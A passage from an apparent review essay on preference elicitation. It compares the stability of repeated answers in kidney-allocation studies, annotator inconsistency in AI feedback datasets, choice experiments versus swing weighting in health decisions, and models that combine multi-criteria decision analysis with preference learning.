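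MCDA is more sensitive to how the analyst divides and scales the criteria. It also relies on the decision maker to object when the model misrepresents her preferences, so choice blindness may matter most here. The renter would surely notice if the analyst told her she had picked A when she strongly preferred B, but she might miss it if the analyst reversed her answer to the fourteenth of thirty trade-offs. Wu cites other studies in which people later favoured faces they had never chosen, or changed how they meant to vote after an experimenter secretly reversed their political answers. An error in the record could therefore change the decision maker's preference.

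An analyst can check for framing effects during the session, for example by asking for the weight on size once as a whole and once in two parts. If the totals differ, the renter has to say which she means, and she may not be able to. In letters that Sugden published, Kahneman argued that people often recognise one of their conflicting answers as closer to their true self. He had noticed informally that people who wouldn't replace a lost theatre ticket often changed their minds when he asked whether they would still buy one after losing the same amount in cash. People who heard the questions in the other order kept to their first answer. But when the questions were about saving lives, people who saw that their answers conflicted were dumbfounded and had no sense that either was right. Sugden doubts that people's judgements about their true selves are any more stable than the choices they are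 supposed to settle. If the renter can't say which weight on size is hers, the analyst can still check whether both weights lead to the same flat.

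## Studies that ask the same person again

In most of the experiments so far, researchers changed the question between answers. A simpler test is to ask the same question again a few days later. Someone who has a settled preference and can report it should give the same answer both times.

### What a repeated answer can show

Suppose the renter compares A and B every Monday and picks B with probability *p*, whatever she said the week before. Any two of her answers then agree with probability

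p² + (1 − p)².

If a person gives her usual answer with probability *p* = 0.8, two of her answers agree 68% of the time. A researcher could correctly report either that she departs from her usual answer 20% of the time or that two of her answers conflict 32% of the time, so figures from different studies often need converting before they can be compared. They also need a baseline for random answers. If she answered six times by tossing a coin, her more frequent answer would still make up about 66% of the total on average, because one side usually comes out ahead.

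Repetition measures stability, but a stable answer can still be wrong. If the renter mistakenly believes that A is damp, she will pick B every Monday. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an annotator who always takes "helpful" to mean informative. She may be highly consistent, but if the developers meant emotionally supportive, her labels don't measure what they intended.

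A person who changes her answer may still have a preference. If A and B are equally good for her, she can alternate between them without ever choosing badly.

### Ten sessions of kidney decisions

Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked people which of two fictional patients should get the only available kidney. They recruited 30 people for one study and 82 for another, and analysed the responses of the 19 and 52 who answered at least half the questions. Each session had 60 comparisons, and people could complete up to ten sessions in two weeks. Six comparisons appeared in every session, with the patients' positions and the order of their features shuffled to make the repeats harder to recognise.

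In the larger study, people gave their usual answer more than 99% of the time on the three easy repeated comparisons and 86–88% of the time on the three hard ones. Participants split almost evenly on one hard comparison between two patients. One patient was underweight, had an elderly dependent, had waited five years and would gain ten years of life. The other was obese, had no dependents, had waited three years and would gain twenty. Only 5 of the 52 participants never changed an answer to any repeated comparison.

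Slips and haste don't seem to explain this. People had to confirm each choice in a window, and they took back fewer than 2% of their choices. They also took longer over their unusual answers, averaging 13.7 seconds in the comparison above, against 9.1 for their usual ones.

Most of the changed answers were on close calls. Boerstler and colleagues estimated how much weight each person gave each feature, then used those weights to calculate how far apart the two patients in a comparison were for that person. On the hard comparisons, answers were steadier when the gap was wider, with a correlation of 0.43. The Bradley–Terry model predicts this pattern. The test was slightly circular, though, because the repeated answers were also used to estimate the weights, and someone who changed their answer on a comparison would tend to get a small gap there.

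Almost any weights fit the easy comparisons, so a model has to learn a person's weights mainly from the hard ones, where answers are least stable. Some of the people who wavered may have found both patients equally deserving. Boerstler and colleagues point out that the patients themselves are not indifferent to the outcome, so a model of such a person should represent her indifference explicitly.

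They also fitted a separate model to each session and checked how often two models predicted the same choice of patient. In the larger study, models of the same person matched on about 80% of all possible comparisons, only slightly more than the roughly 73% for models of different people.

The true contrast is probably larger. Models fitted to a simulated participant who followed one fixed rule agreed with each other only 89% of the time, which means much of the disagreement comes from having just 60 answers per session. The models of different people used all of each person's sessions, which reduced this error and made them look more alike by comparison.

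### Four patterns of change

The same group then ran a much larger study, *Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025), which asked participants to complete five sessions of 60 comparisons, about two days apart on average. Each patient was described by eight features, such as years of life gained, child dependents, past violent crimes and the chance of rejecting the kidney. Six comparisons appeared twice in every session. The results cover only the 404 of 1,410 participants who gave valid answers in at least three sessions. They may be more conscientious than those who dropped out, so the study may understate how unstable answers are.

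People departed from their usual answer about 6–20% of the time on average, depending on the comparison. They were steadiest when one feature favoured one patient and seven favoured the other, and less steady when the features were evenly split. Since each person saw a comparison six to ten times, tossing a coin would have produced departures 34–38% of the time, and the least stable comparisons had more than half that rate.

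Answers were also less stable among people who spread their attention over more features and among those who took longer to decide. Keswani and colleagues conclude that the instability is not just random noise. The link between instability and difficulty doesn't show this, because random utility models also predict that people change their answers more often when two options are close.

To see whether people's rules changed as well as their answers, Keswani and colleagues fitted a model to each session and calculated

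(observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

for pairs of sessions. If two models agree on 85% of comparisons when chance would give 50%, the result is 0.7. Agreement fell as the time between sessions grew, but the correlation was only −0.12. They then split the participants at the median on both measures, which gave four groups.

| Group | People | Repeated answers | Fitted models | Behaviour over the sessions |
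|---|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | 147 | stable | stable | Used few features and relied more and more on the main one |
| C2 | 49 | stable | unstable | Started with more features, then narrowed in the same way |
| C3 | 55 | unstable | stable | Used many features throughout |
| C4 | 153 | unstable | unstable | Used the most features and kept changing their importance |

A median split labels about half of the people unstable, no matter how steady the group is overall. The two measures are also hard to separate (their correlation is 0.65), because erratic answers make any model fitted to 60 choices erratic too. C4 may therefore include both people whose values shifted and people who applied fixed values carelessly. The people in C4 decided faster than those in C3, which fits carelessness a little better than shifting values.

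### Predicting people who waver

Keswani and colleagues also trained neural networks on 80% of each person's answers and tested them on the rest. A network that used the Bradley–Terry model had an error rate 16 percentage points higher in C4 than in C1. Some of this gap is unavoidable. If someone gives her usual answer to a question only 80% of the time, even a model that always predicts that answer will be wrong 20% of the time.

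A single pooled model did worse than the individual models in every group. This supports modelling people separately, but the pooled model also had a different design. It was a version of GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, that took the comparisons as text and was trained on half of everyone's answers. A pooled network with the same design as the individual ones might have done better.

An experiment with chatbots found a much smaller benefit. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) invited back 530 people who had rated AI answers for the PRISM data set two years earlier. Each person talked to four models without knowing which was which. People preferred a model trained on everyone's old ratings to a generic one, but adapting the training to each individual added only a marginal gain.

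The amount and age of the data may explain the difference. The kidney models had 180 to 300 answers per person, all about the same eight features and collected within about two weeks. PRISM had about 45 ratings per person, on whatever topics people brought up two years earlier. The experiment can't separate the effect of having few ratings from the effect of changed preferences.

### What people said mattered to them

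At the end of the fifth session, Keswani and colleagues asked participants how they had decided. Participants scored the influence of each of the eight features on a seven-point scale, ranked the features, and could describe their strategy in words. The researchers compared these reports with each feature's importance in the models fitted to participants' choices.

The gap between reported scores and inferred importance was largest in C1 and C2, the groups with the most stable answers. Keswani and colleagues suggest that these people relied on very few features but reported several others as relevant.

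The scale could produce such a gap. Suppose a participant nearly always picks the patient with more years to gain and looks at other features only to break ties. Her choices give years of life almost all the importance. On the questionnaire, she might score years of life 3 and four other features 1 each, which gives years of life only 43% of the total. Both reports can be honest, since the other features matter to her when years of life are equal. (The next section describes how researchers have modelled such rules of thumb from kidney data.) The question also didn't specify how large a difference in each feature to consider, so Morton's objection to questions about importance applies too.

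The result is also fragile. Only the 132 people who completed all five sessions answered these questions, and the difference in scores between the groups was on the edge of statistical significance (p = 0.05). Rankings and written descriptions did not differ significantly. If stable people misunderstood their own priorities, their rankings should probably have shown it too.

### Asking annotators again

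AI developers rarely ask the same annotator to judge the same answer twice. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* reports a small exception.

In the 2026 paper, people compared two chatbot answers to their own past queries, one written with access to personal information about them and one without. Three days later, ten of them judged 75 of the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer 68% of the time. They did so 74% of the time when they had first called one answer much better, and 59% when they had called it slightly better. With so few comparisons, that difference could be chance.

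By the formula above, 68% agreement corresponds to people giving their usual answer 80% of the time, about as often as on the least stable kidney comparisons. The true rate may be a little higher, because a second verdict of "about the same" counted as a change.

The researchers then trained a reward model on only the strong preferences, and it predicted 73% of them correctly. If people repeat a strong preference 74% of the time, even a model that always predicted each person's usual answer would be right only about 85% of the time. Some of a reward model's apparent error may therefore come from people answering inconsistently.

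### Answers without an opinion

In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse reported that many people gave essentially random answers when asked the same political question months apart. Researchers call such answers non-attitudes. The person has no opinion but answers anyway, to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant.

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that AI feedback contains non-attitudes too, and that developers should look for them before deciding how to combine annotators' judgements. They distinguish four types of response. Each example in the table is a pair or set of scores that one PRISM participant gave to the same exchange.

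| Type | What lies behind the answer | Example | Suggested treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | No preference | A chatbot's reply to "Hello" scored 10, 50 and 100 | Exclude it or give it less weight |
| Constructed preference | A judgement formed on the spot from whatever stands out | A neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model scored 87 and 54 | Improve the question and interpret with caution |
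| Measurement artefact | Confusion or inattention | A reply that only repeated the user's words scored 47 and 1 | Fix the task or screen annotators |
| Genuine preference | A real attitude, perhaps not fully settled | A reply agreeing with a political statement scored 63 and 85 | Train on it, allowing for disagreement between people |

To measure inconsistency, Ghafouri and colleagues paired similar prompts that the same person had rated, and counted a conflict when the two scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100. They found conflicts in 136 of 683 pairs (20%) in PRISM and 240 of 673 pairs (36%) in PluriHarms, where people rate how harmful a prompt is.

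These percentages are hard to interpret. Of the 136 conflicts in PRISM, only 65 involved identical answers from the chatbot. In almost all the others, someone had given different scores to different answers to the same prompt, which is what the task asked for. A robustness check with the same similarity threshold used a much larger set of 43,933 pairs and found conflicts in 55% of them. Many of those pairs are probably also different answers to the same prompt, since a PRISM conversation opens with up to four models answering one prompt.

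Even scoring identical answers may not be a retest. In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024), participants scored two answers from the same model together after the opening turn. Some of these pairs may have been identical, and a person who has to score the same text twice may move the sliders arbitrarily. The whole task took about 70 minutes on average, so these data can't show whether preferences last for days or months.

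Ghafouri and colleagues classified the 44 conflicts in which the prompt, answer and model were all identical. They judged 25 (57%) to be non-attitudes, 14 constructed preferences, 4 artefacts and 1 a genuine but unsettled preference. The sample contained only inconsistent ratings, so a settled preference could not appear in it, and Ghafouri and colleagues accept that they can't estimate how common each type is among all annotations.

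They draw some support from the fact that every conflict over a greeting or similar small talk was labelled a non-attitude. But a main criterion for that label was that the content gave no plausible basis for a preference, so the result largely follows from the definition.

### Seven pairs of prompts

The PluriHarms figure comes from seven pairs of prompts rated by up to 100 people. Nobody rated the same prompt twice, so Ghafouri and colleagues had to lower their similarity threshold from 0.9 to 0.7. One researcher judged that the two prompts meant the same thing in only three pairs. In the other four, one prompt was more harmful, so a 15-point gap in ratings could be correct. For example, people rated a request for pupils' personal details 23 points more harmful than a question about how a school records grades.

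The three equivalent pairs are better evidence. About 17% of ratings on them differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version. The wording seems to have affected a judgement formed on the spot, though a slip with the slider could produce the same ratings.

The finding with the largest practical consequences is that, as mentioned earlier, more consistent annotators tended to give stricter harm ratings. The gap between the more and less consistent halves averaged 13 points. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the less consistent half, the majority judgment on whether a prompt was harmful changed for 18.6% of prompts.

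But here they measured inconsistency in a different way. They grouped prompts into themes, such as privacy or self-harm, and divided the variance of a person's ratings within a theme by the variance expected if they had drawn the same number of her ratings at random:

inconsistency = variance within the theme / expected variance of random ratings.

Suppose one annotator gives all five privacy prompts a score of 90, while another gives them 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 because some seem much worse than others. The second annotator will usually get the higher inconsistency score, even if she would repeat every rating the next day. Someone who condemns everything in a theme gets a low inconsistency score and a high average harm rating. The link between consistency and harm ratings is based on this score, so it may partly reflect the difference between people who judge by topic and people who judge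 case by case.

The flipped verdicts also came from simulated panels of five annotators. Using only the more consistent half of annotators changed the verdict on 17 prompts, but using only the less consistent half also changed it on 11. Some prompts are so close to the threshold that almost any change of panel would flip them. Still, the experiment shows that a filter can change the result, so developers have reason to check whether theirs does.

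### Inattention and better noise models

A simpler explanation for inconsistent ratings is that annotators weren't paying attention. Ghafouri and colleagues reply that the inconsistencies vary with wording and content, and persist among people who pass attention checks and answer clear cases consistently. This rules out a few people clicking at random throughout, but not brief lapses, which are most likely on dull items such as greetings, where many of the reported non-attitudes occurred.

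Another objection is that developers can already handle inconsistency with richer noise models, for instance by estimating a separate precision for each annotator. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that such models can be useful. If someone chooses A over B in 75% of contexts, she has a weak preference for A, and training on it is reasonable. But they argue that the four types need different treatment, which extra parameters in a noise model can't provide. For example, a developer should discard an answer with no opinion behind it and rewrite a question whose wording decides the answer.

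That argument is convincing within its scope. They also claim that noise models can't account for the inconsistency because inconsistent annotators tend to be lenient, but this claim is weaker because it depends on the theme-based measure. They leave open whether filtering or reweighting annotators would improve a reward model.

*PluriHarms* (2026) gives evidence that many of these ratings do contain opinions. It reports that models adapted to individual annotators predicted harm ratings significantly better than models of the consensus. If most ratings were non-attitudes, knowing who gave them would help little. The annotators were all English speakers in the United States and rated prompts without seeing any answers, so the result may not apply to ordinary chatbot feedback.

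Developers could settle much of this by collecting real repeats. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5–8% of each annotator's items, preferably in another session, with at least 15–20 repeats per person. Repeating 5% of 10,000 annotations at 50 cents each would add $250 to a bill of $5,000. Having 15–20 repeats per person is enough to spot someone who answers at random but not to rank careful annotators. With 20 repeats, a person whose true rate of agreement with their earlier answers is 80% could easily score from 60% to 95%.

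### Learning or noise

A model should ignore a change in someone's answer that comes from tiredness, but follow one that comes from thinking more about the question. Keswani and colleagues show how hard it is to tell these apart. People in C1 and C2 came to rely more on one feature. They may have been saving effort, which would make their early answers the better guide, or practice may have helped them work out what mattered to them, which would make their later answers better. People in C3 and C4 may not have formed a view yet, or they may think each decision about a kidney deserves fresh consideration.

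The timing of the changes helps a little in distinguishing a real change from random variation. Suppose someone sees the same comparison eight times and picks each patient four times. If the order is random, there is only about a 3% chance that all four choices of one patient come before all four of the other. That pattern is therefore evidence of a real change, but either fatigue or reflection can cause it.

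Prediction errors are ambiguous in the same way. Keswani and colleagues trained models on one session and tested them on later ones. For C4, the error rate rose significantly with the number of comparisons since training in three out of four cases. Constant random noise would not explain this rise, but it could mean that people's priorities had changed or that their answers had become more careless.

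This is Armstrong and Mindermann's problem applied to answers given over time. The available remedies conflict. Giving recent choices more weight suits a person who is learning, but if she is getting tired, it gives the most weight to her worst answers. A noise-robust loss limits the influence of surprising answers, including those that show she has changed her mind for a good reason.

Keswani and colleagues conclude that researchers need to collect people's reasons as well as their choices. An analyst could show a participant her two answers and ask which she stands by and why. Her explanation might be wrong, since people in the choice-blindness experiments sometimes justified choices they never made, but the analyst can test it. If the participant says she switched because she had started to care more about patients' children, then child dependents should also count for more in the other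 comparisons she made that day.

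## Studies that compare or combine the two approaches

Asking a participant which of two conflicting answers she stands by adds a step from MCDA to a method that learns from choices. It would help to know how the results of the two approaches differ, but Hüllermeier and Słowiński consider experiments on this meaningless because there is no shared truth and the decision maker is also learning. They add that each method transforms people's answers in its own way and brings its own bias into the interaction, so the results will differ.

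These points mean that no single score can show which approach is better, but researchers can still make narrower comparisons. They can ask the same people both kinds of question and check whether the resulting weights agree. They can also test both models on new choices, record how many people give up on each method, and ask people which model represents them better. Each measure has a weakness, but a method that did badly on all of them would be hard to defend. Two methods can agree because they share a bias, a model has an advantage when the new choices resemble the questions it learned from, and people may endorse a model because its graph looks convincing.

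### Choice experiments and swing weighting

Health researchers have made the most direct comparisons, because regulators want to know how patients weigh benefits against side effects. In a discrete choice experiment, people choose between hypothetical options that differ on several criteria, and the researcher fits a random utility model to their choices. *Discrete choice experiment versus swing-weighting* (Whichello, Smith and colleagues, 2023) reports a study in which 459 Dutch adults with diabetes completed both a choice experiment and a swing-weighting exercise about devices that measure blood sugar. In the choice experiment, patients chose between two devices 12 times, and each time also said whether they would take the chosen device over an ordinary fingerprick test. In the swing-weighting exercise, they ranked seven improvements, each from the worst level of a criterion to the best,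 and gave each improvement up to 100 points.

The first column of figures below divides each criterion's effect in the fitted choice model by the sum of all seven effects.

| Criterion | Weight from choices | Weight from swing weighting |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly cost | 53% | 17% |
| Precision | 15% | 16% |
| Skin irritation | 11% | 12% |
| Fingerpricks per day | 9% | 15% |
| Effort | 5% | 13% |
| Alarms | 4% | 12% |
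| Type of information | 4% | 14% |

Cost ranked first and precision second under both methods. But cost was 14.9 times as important as the least important criterion when importance was estimated from choices, while the largest swing weight was only 1.4 times the smallest.

A small part of this gap comes from the wider ranges in the swing exercise. The swing exercise covered a range from four fingerpricks a day to none, while the devices in the choice experiment required two or none. Its ranges for effort and skin irritation were also wider. If we extend the choice results in proportion to these wider ranges, and double the effect of effort, cost still gets about 46% of the weight.

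Whichello and colleagues suspect that swing weighting itself tends to flatten the weights, because a patient can give one improvement a high score without having to lower another. More than 55% of the patients gave at least two improvements the same number of points. However, the researchers also calculated weights from the rankings alone, with a formula that always gives a patient's first choice 37% of the weight and the seventh 2%. The average weights still ranged only from 11% to 18%, which generous scoring can't explain. The patients must have ranked the improvements in very different orders. If they had ranked them at random, every average would have been about 14%.

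Some of this is probably real disagreement, because the choice model also found large differences between patients in how much cost mattered. But confusion would produce the same pattern, and there are signs that the swing exercise confused some patients. On a scale from 1 to 6, patients rated it 3.9 for ease of understanding, compared with 4.7 for the choices, and 165 people dropped out during it, compared with 101 during the choices.

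The study also bears on the objection that decision makers learn what they want during elicitation. Half the patients did the choice task first and half did the swing exercise first, and the order did not significantly affect the results of either. If patients had learned much about what they wanted from the first task, their answers to the second should have changed. They might learn more in a session with an analyst than from an online form.

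Veldwijk, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Comparing Discrete Choice Experiment with Swing Weighting to Estimate Attribute Relative Importance*, ran a similar comparison with 307 lung cancer patients in Italy and Belgium. The criteria were five-year survival, extreme tiredness, skin problems, hair loss and how patients receive the treatment. This time the patients agreed on what mattered most. Survival averaged 42–43% of the weight, and the formula based on rankings gives the top-ranked of five criteria 46%, so nearly everyone must have ranked survival first.

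Survival ranked first with both methods, but it got 59–63% of the weight from choices and 31–33% from swing weighting. This difference could affect treatment. Among the Italian patients, hair loss got 8% from choices and 14% from swing weighting. If each percentage point of survival is worth the same, the choices imply that avoiding complete hair loss is worth about 4 points of five-year survival, while the swing weights imply almost 13. A drug that spared patients' hair but lowered their five-year survival from 40% to 32% would therefore be worthwhile according to the swing weights but not according to the choices.

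This result also helps address a technical concern about the diabetes study. Whichello and colleagues took their choice weights from the average coefficients, which gives more influence to patients who respond strongly and consistently. Veldwijk and colleagues calculated each patient's weights before averaging them, and still found a large gap.

Both teams prefer the choice experiment, partly because its weights differ more between criteria. That isn't evidence of accuracy, since a method that gave all the weight to cost would produce even larger differences. In Slovic's experiments, people gave the most important criterion more weight when choosing than when matching, so the choices may overstate the importance of survival and the points may understate it. Veldwijk and colleagues had 14 patients repeat the rating with a fixed total of 100 points, so giving one criterion more points meant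 giving others fewer. The weights moved closer to those from the choices, but the group was too small for a firm conclusion. Neither team checked its weights against the same patients' later choices.

Participants also completed the swing weighting without an analyst. Veldwijk and colleagues acknowledge that the method was originally designed for sessions with a trained facilitator, who could have asked a patient whether she would really give up 13 points of survival to keep her hair. The two studies therefore compare question formats rather than MCDA and preference learning as a whole. Without a facilitator, choice tasks took no more effort than swing weighting. In the lung cancer study, 65–75% of patients found each task easy or very easy to understand and answer, with little difference between the two.

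Swing weighting still has some practical advantages: it gives each person's weights directly, works with small samples, and can handle more criteria than choice experiments. *Strengthening the evidence-base of integrated care for people with multi-morbidity in Europe* describes a project that uses both methods for this reason. Its researchers run choice experiments on a core set of outcomes and use swing weighting for the full list, which would be too long for a single choice.

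### Different weights, different treatment

In *A comparison of analytic hierarchy process and conjoint analysis methods*, IJzerman and colleagues (2012) studied treatments for drop-foot, a difficulty in lifting the front of the foot that can follow a stroke. They sent 142 patients one survey with questions for both AHP and conjoint analysis, which works from judgements on whole options, and analysed 89 replies. A panel of experts scored five treatments on each criterion, and the researchers combined those scores with each patient's two sets of weights, one from each method.

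The two methods produced similar weights for the main criteria. Clinical outcome got 0.30 of the weight in AHP and 0.33 in conjoint analysis, and the risk of complications got about 0.2 in both. But soft tissue surgery came first for nearly all patients with the AHP weights, whereas more than half would have been better off with orthopaedic shoes according to the conjoint weights.

The difference came mainly from two topics.

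| Topic | AHP | Conjoint analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Impact of the treatment | 0.06 (one criterion) | 0.28 (two criteria) |
| Cosmetics and comfort | 0.28 (two criteria) | 0.05 (one criterion) |

IJzerman and colleagues conclude that AHP overestimated the appeal of surgery because its criteria had vague labels. The conjoint questions described realistic treatments, while the AHP questions asked patients to compare phrases such as "impact of treatment" without saying what the impact was. Morton raises the same objection to questions about importance, and in this study the problem changed the recommendation.

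The table suggests that the splitting bias found by Weber and colleagues is another cause, since each topic got far more weight in the method that split it into two criteria. Splitting is unlikely to explain the whole difference, because the weights rose about fivefold rather than twofold, but it could have contributed under either method. An earlier conference abstract, *Comparison of analytic hierarchy process and conjoint analysis methods* (2010), concluded that the structure of the decision, its framing and its labels matter more than the choice of method. If so, a fair comparison needs the same criteria, ranges and wording in both methods, and these studies only partly met that condition.

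### Choosing between two models of oneself

In *WeBuildAI*, Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019) built both kinds of model for each participant and asked participants which one represented them better. They worked with 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh charity that matches surplus food from shops with organisations that can use it. Sending food to the nearest recipient saves volunteers time, but donors are often in wealthier areas, so the poorest recipients can miss out. A fifth of recipients were getting 70% of the donations. The charity wanted an algorithm to recommend recipients. The researchers asked its donors, recipient organisations, volunteers and staff how the algorithm should weigh eight factors, such as travel time, poverty rate and the number of weeks since the last donation.

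In the first session, each participant chose between two possible recipients 40–50 times, and the researchers fitted a weighted sum with random noise to those choices. In the second, each participant wrote a rule by giving points to different levels of each factor. Thirteen people then answered another 50–100 comparisons to update their learned models. Before the final session, each participant answered 50 new comparisons. Participants then saw both of their models as graphs, labelled only X and Y, and went through every comparison on which the models' predictions differed from each other or from the participant's answer.

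Of the 15 people who completed these sessions, 10 chose the learned model and 5 chose the rule they had written. Among the 14 with accuracy figures, the learned models correctly predicted an average of 83% of the new answers and the written rules 78%. The learned model was more accurate for 10 people, less accurate for 3 and equally accurate for 1.

People who chose the learned model often said it balanced the factors with more nuance. Some also preferred its linear scoring to the stepped scoring in their own rules. Four of the five who chose their written rule said it was better at weighing the factors that mattered to them and leaving out those that didn't. For example, a learned model might give steadily more weight to larger organisations even though the participant thought size was irrelevant.

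The fifth, who worked for a shelter and food pantry, chose his rule although it predicted 76% of his answers and the learned model predicted 90%. He thought a policy should follow from principles and not from case-by-case decisions, and he trusted neither his own comparisons nor a model built on them. A person may therefore endorse a model that predicts his answers less accurately than another. He picked the worse model by the standards of machine learning, but there is no reason to overrule him if the purpose was to represent the policy he would defend.

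A member of the charity's staff made the opposite choice. Her written rule favoured recipients in poor areas. The comparisons made her think about daily operations, and the model learned from them gave more weight to travel time. She liked the rule because it pushed her beyond that outlook, but she chose the learned model because travel time and the date of the last donation mattered most in practice. Several participants said the comparisons felt emotional because they brought real organisations to mind, and one called writing a rule "robotic". As in the preference reversal experiments, the task influenced the values people expressed.

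The counts don't show that learned models are generally better. Lee and colleagues point out that many people had built the learned model last, so it reflected their most recent thinking. The test questions also took the same form as its training questions, and the group was small, with 15 volunteers at one charity. Participants spent about the same amount of time on each model, so a difference in effort doesn't explain the result.

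The study gives better evidence for using the methods in turn. In the comparisons, one volunteer had sometimes favoured small organisations and sometimes large ones. When she had to write a rule, she decided that size shouldn't matter, then used a new set of comparisons to check whether she could stick to that. The first comparisons had shown her cases she wouldn't have thought of, and writing the rule made her resolve a conflict that a model treating inconsistent choices as noise would have averaged out.

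The chosen models then voted on each donation by Borda's rule. All but one participant thought that some groups should have more votes than others, and on average they gave the staff 46% of the voting power, recipient organisations 24%, volunteers 19% and donors 11%. In tests on past donations, the resulting algorithm distributed food more equitably than the charity's dispatchers had, without making deliveries less efficient. The charity's staff also learned from the models that they had been wrong to assume volunteers cared mainly about short journeys. The people who eat the food had no models of their own, and staff at the recipient organisations spoke for them.

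### An MCDA model with noisy answers

The food charity kept the learned model and the written rule separate. Other researchers merge the approaches in what Hüllermeier and Słowiński call multi-criteria preference learning. They take a value function from MCDA, in which a better score never counts against an option, and place it inside a model of noisy responses from machine learning. If the renter marks listings as worth viewing or not, the chance that she accepts a flat with value U is

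P(yes) = 1 / (1 + exp(−γ(U − β))).

Here β is the value at which she is equally likely to say yes or no, and γ is her precision. Swing weighting gave B a value of 62, C 56 and A 54. If β is 55 and γ is 0.2, she accepts B 80% of the time, C 55% and A 45%. The learner infers the weights, β and γ from her verdicts alone.

This arrangement lets the learner keep answers that an analyst would have to correct or set aside. For example, it can treat the renter's conflicting verdicts on flats C and D as two noisy answers and still value D, which was better on every criterion, above C. When data are scarce, the requirement that better scores never lower a flat's value also stops the learner from inferring from a few odd verdicts that she dislikes short commutes. But the requirement is wrong for any criterion that isn't monotonic.

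Researchers have also fitted other MCDA models to data. Hüllermeier and Słowiński list evolutionary algorithms that estimate the parameters of ELECTRE methods from examples, and neural networks that infer the thresholds of several sorting procedures. An analyst who uses these methods does not have to ask people for thresholds that they find hard to state.

The combined approach uses the form of an MCDA model but omits the conversation with the decision maker. If the judgments come from thousands of renters, the weights describe a population, and Hüllermeier and Słowiński say that such a model should let preferences vary with people's characteristics. If the judgments come from one renter, there may be too few to estimate much. In either case, fitting the model doesn't give a renter a chance to object to it, so someone has to add that step.

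### Criteria that depend on each other

A combined model can also represent criteria that interact. The most common tool is the Choquet integral, which gives a weight μ to every set of criteria and not just to each one. To value an option, sort its scores from lowest to highest as x₁, x₂, …, xₙ, let x₀ be zero, and calculate

V = Σ (xᵢ − xᵢ₋₁) · μ(Sᵢ),

where Sᵢ is the set of criteria on which the option scores at least xᵢ. The set of all criteria has a weight of 1. If the weight of each set is the sum of the weights of its members, the result is an ordinary weighted sum.

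Suppose the renter cares most about flats that are both cheap and close. Cheapness and commute have weights of 0.3 each, but 0.9 together. Size has 0.1 alone, and 0.4 together with either of the others. Flat C scores 60, 60 and 40. All three criteria reach 40, and cheapness and commute together reach 60, so

V(C) = 40 · 1 + 20 · 0.9 = 58.

Flat B scores 40, 90 and 50. All three criteria reach 40, commute and size reach 50, and commute alone reaches 90:

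V(B) = 40 · 1 + 10 · 0.4 + 40 · 0.3 = 56.

The same calculation gives A 47. This reproduces the ranking C, B, A, which no weighted sum could fit.

Curved scales also reproduced it, on the assumption that points above 60 hardly mattered to her. The two explanations fit her answers equally well but lead to different advice. For a flat that scores 90 on commute and 50 on size, raising the cheapness score from 60 to 80 adds nothing to the flat's value under the curved scales, but raises it from 68 to 80 under the Choquet integral. To tell the two explanations apart, a learner needs data on flats like these, while an analyst can ask her about the rise directly.

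This flexibility requires more weights. The learner has to estimate six for three criteria and 1,022 for ten. Nobody could answer questions about all 1,022, which is one reason to estimate them from data. Researchers often allow interactions only between pairs of criteria, which reduces the number of weights for ten criteria to 54. The method also compares scores across criteria, so a score of 60 for cheapness has to mean the same level of satisfaction as a score of 60 for commute. A weighted sum doesn't need that assumption, because adjusting its weights can compensate for a change of scale.

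### Rules of thumb in kidney decisions

People may also simplify each criterion before they weigh it against the others. In a 2025 interview study by Keswani and colleagues, participants explained how they decided which patient should get a kidney. Some considered only whether a patient had dependents, not how many. Others counted the features that favoured each patient and chose the one with more. One participant worried about leaving such decisions to AI systems because "they don't think like a human".

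Cousins, Keswani and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment*, designed a model that learns a person's decision rules from their choices. The model first edits each feature, for example by turning the number of dependents into "none" or "some", or by ignoring past crimes. It then combines the edited features into a decision. It estimates the editing rules separately for each person, without being given them in advance.

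The form of the model follows from a few axioms about the probability of choosing one option over another. The order in which the options appear must not matter. The probability of choosing *a* over *c* must depend only on the probabilities for *a* against *b* and *b* against *c*. There is also a technical condition, that for every option and every probability strictly between 0 and 1, some other option produces exactly that probability. Finally, the effect of changing two features together must follow from the effects of changing each one alone. Cousins and colleagues prove that the probability of choosing *a* over *b* is then

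σ(Σ [hᵢ(aᵢ) − hᵢ(bᵢ)]),

where hᵢ is the editing rule for feature *i* and σ is an S-shaped curve. With a logistic curve, this is an additive value function inside a Bradley–Terry model. A psychological theory of shortcuts has arrived at the same structure as multi-criteria preference learning, and the last axiom does the work that preferential independence does in MCDA. A weaker version of that axiom lets some features change how the person edits the others.

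Cousins and colleagues stress that their axioms are weaker than the classical ones. Each is weaker on its own, but the first three together still give every option a single value, which rules out some real behaviour. If someone picks A over B two-thirds of the time and B over C two-thirds of the time, then under the logistic version she must pick A over C 80% of the time. The renter with three moods picked A over C only a third of the time. Choosing between patients by counting the features in each one's favour can also produce a cycle, in which the first patient beats the second on two features out of three, the second beats the third on two, and the third beats the first on two. The additive model can represent this counting rule only if the person first reduces each feature to yes or no, so it can't capture every rule recorded in the interviews.

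The researchers tested the model on choices made by 55 participants in Boerstler and colleagues' two kidney studies, and on choices by five simulated people who followed known rules of thumb. For each person, they trained every model on 70% of the choices and tested it on the rest. The table gives the average accuracy of the two-stage model with logistic noise and of some other models.

| Model | 15 people | 40 people | 5 simulated people |
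|---|---|---|---|
| Two-stage model | 90% | 90% | 89% |
| Logistic regression (a weighted sum) | 90% | 89% | 85% |
| Drift-diffusion | 89% | 88% | – |
| Neural network | 89% | 86% | 87% |
| Decision tree | 83% | 79% | 82% |

For real people, editing rules added almost nothing to the accuracy of a weighted sum. The drift-diffusion model also uses response times. It assumes people decide once the evidence builds up to a threshold, so a slow answer suggests a close call. Even with this extra information, its predictions were no better than a weighted sum's.

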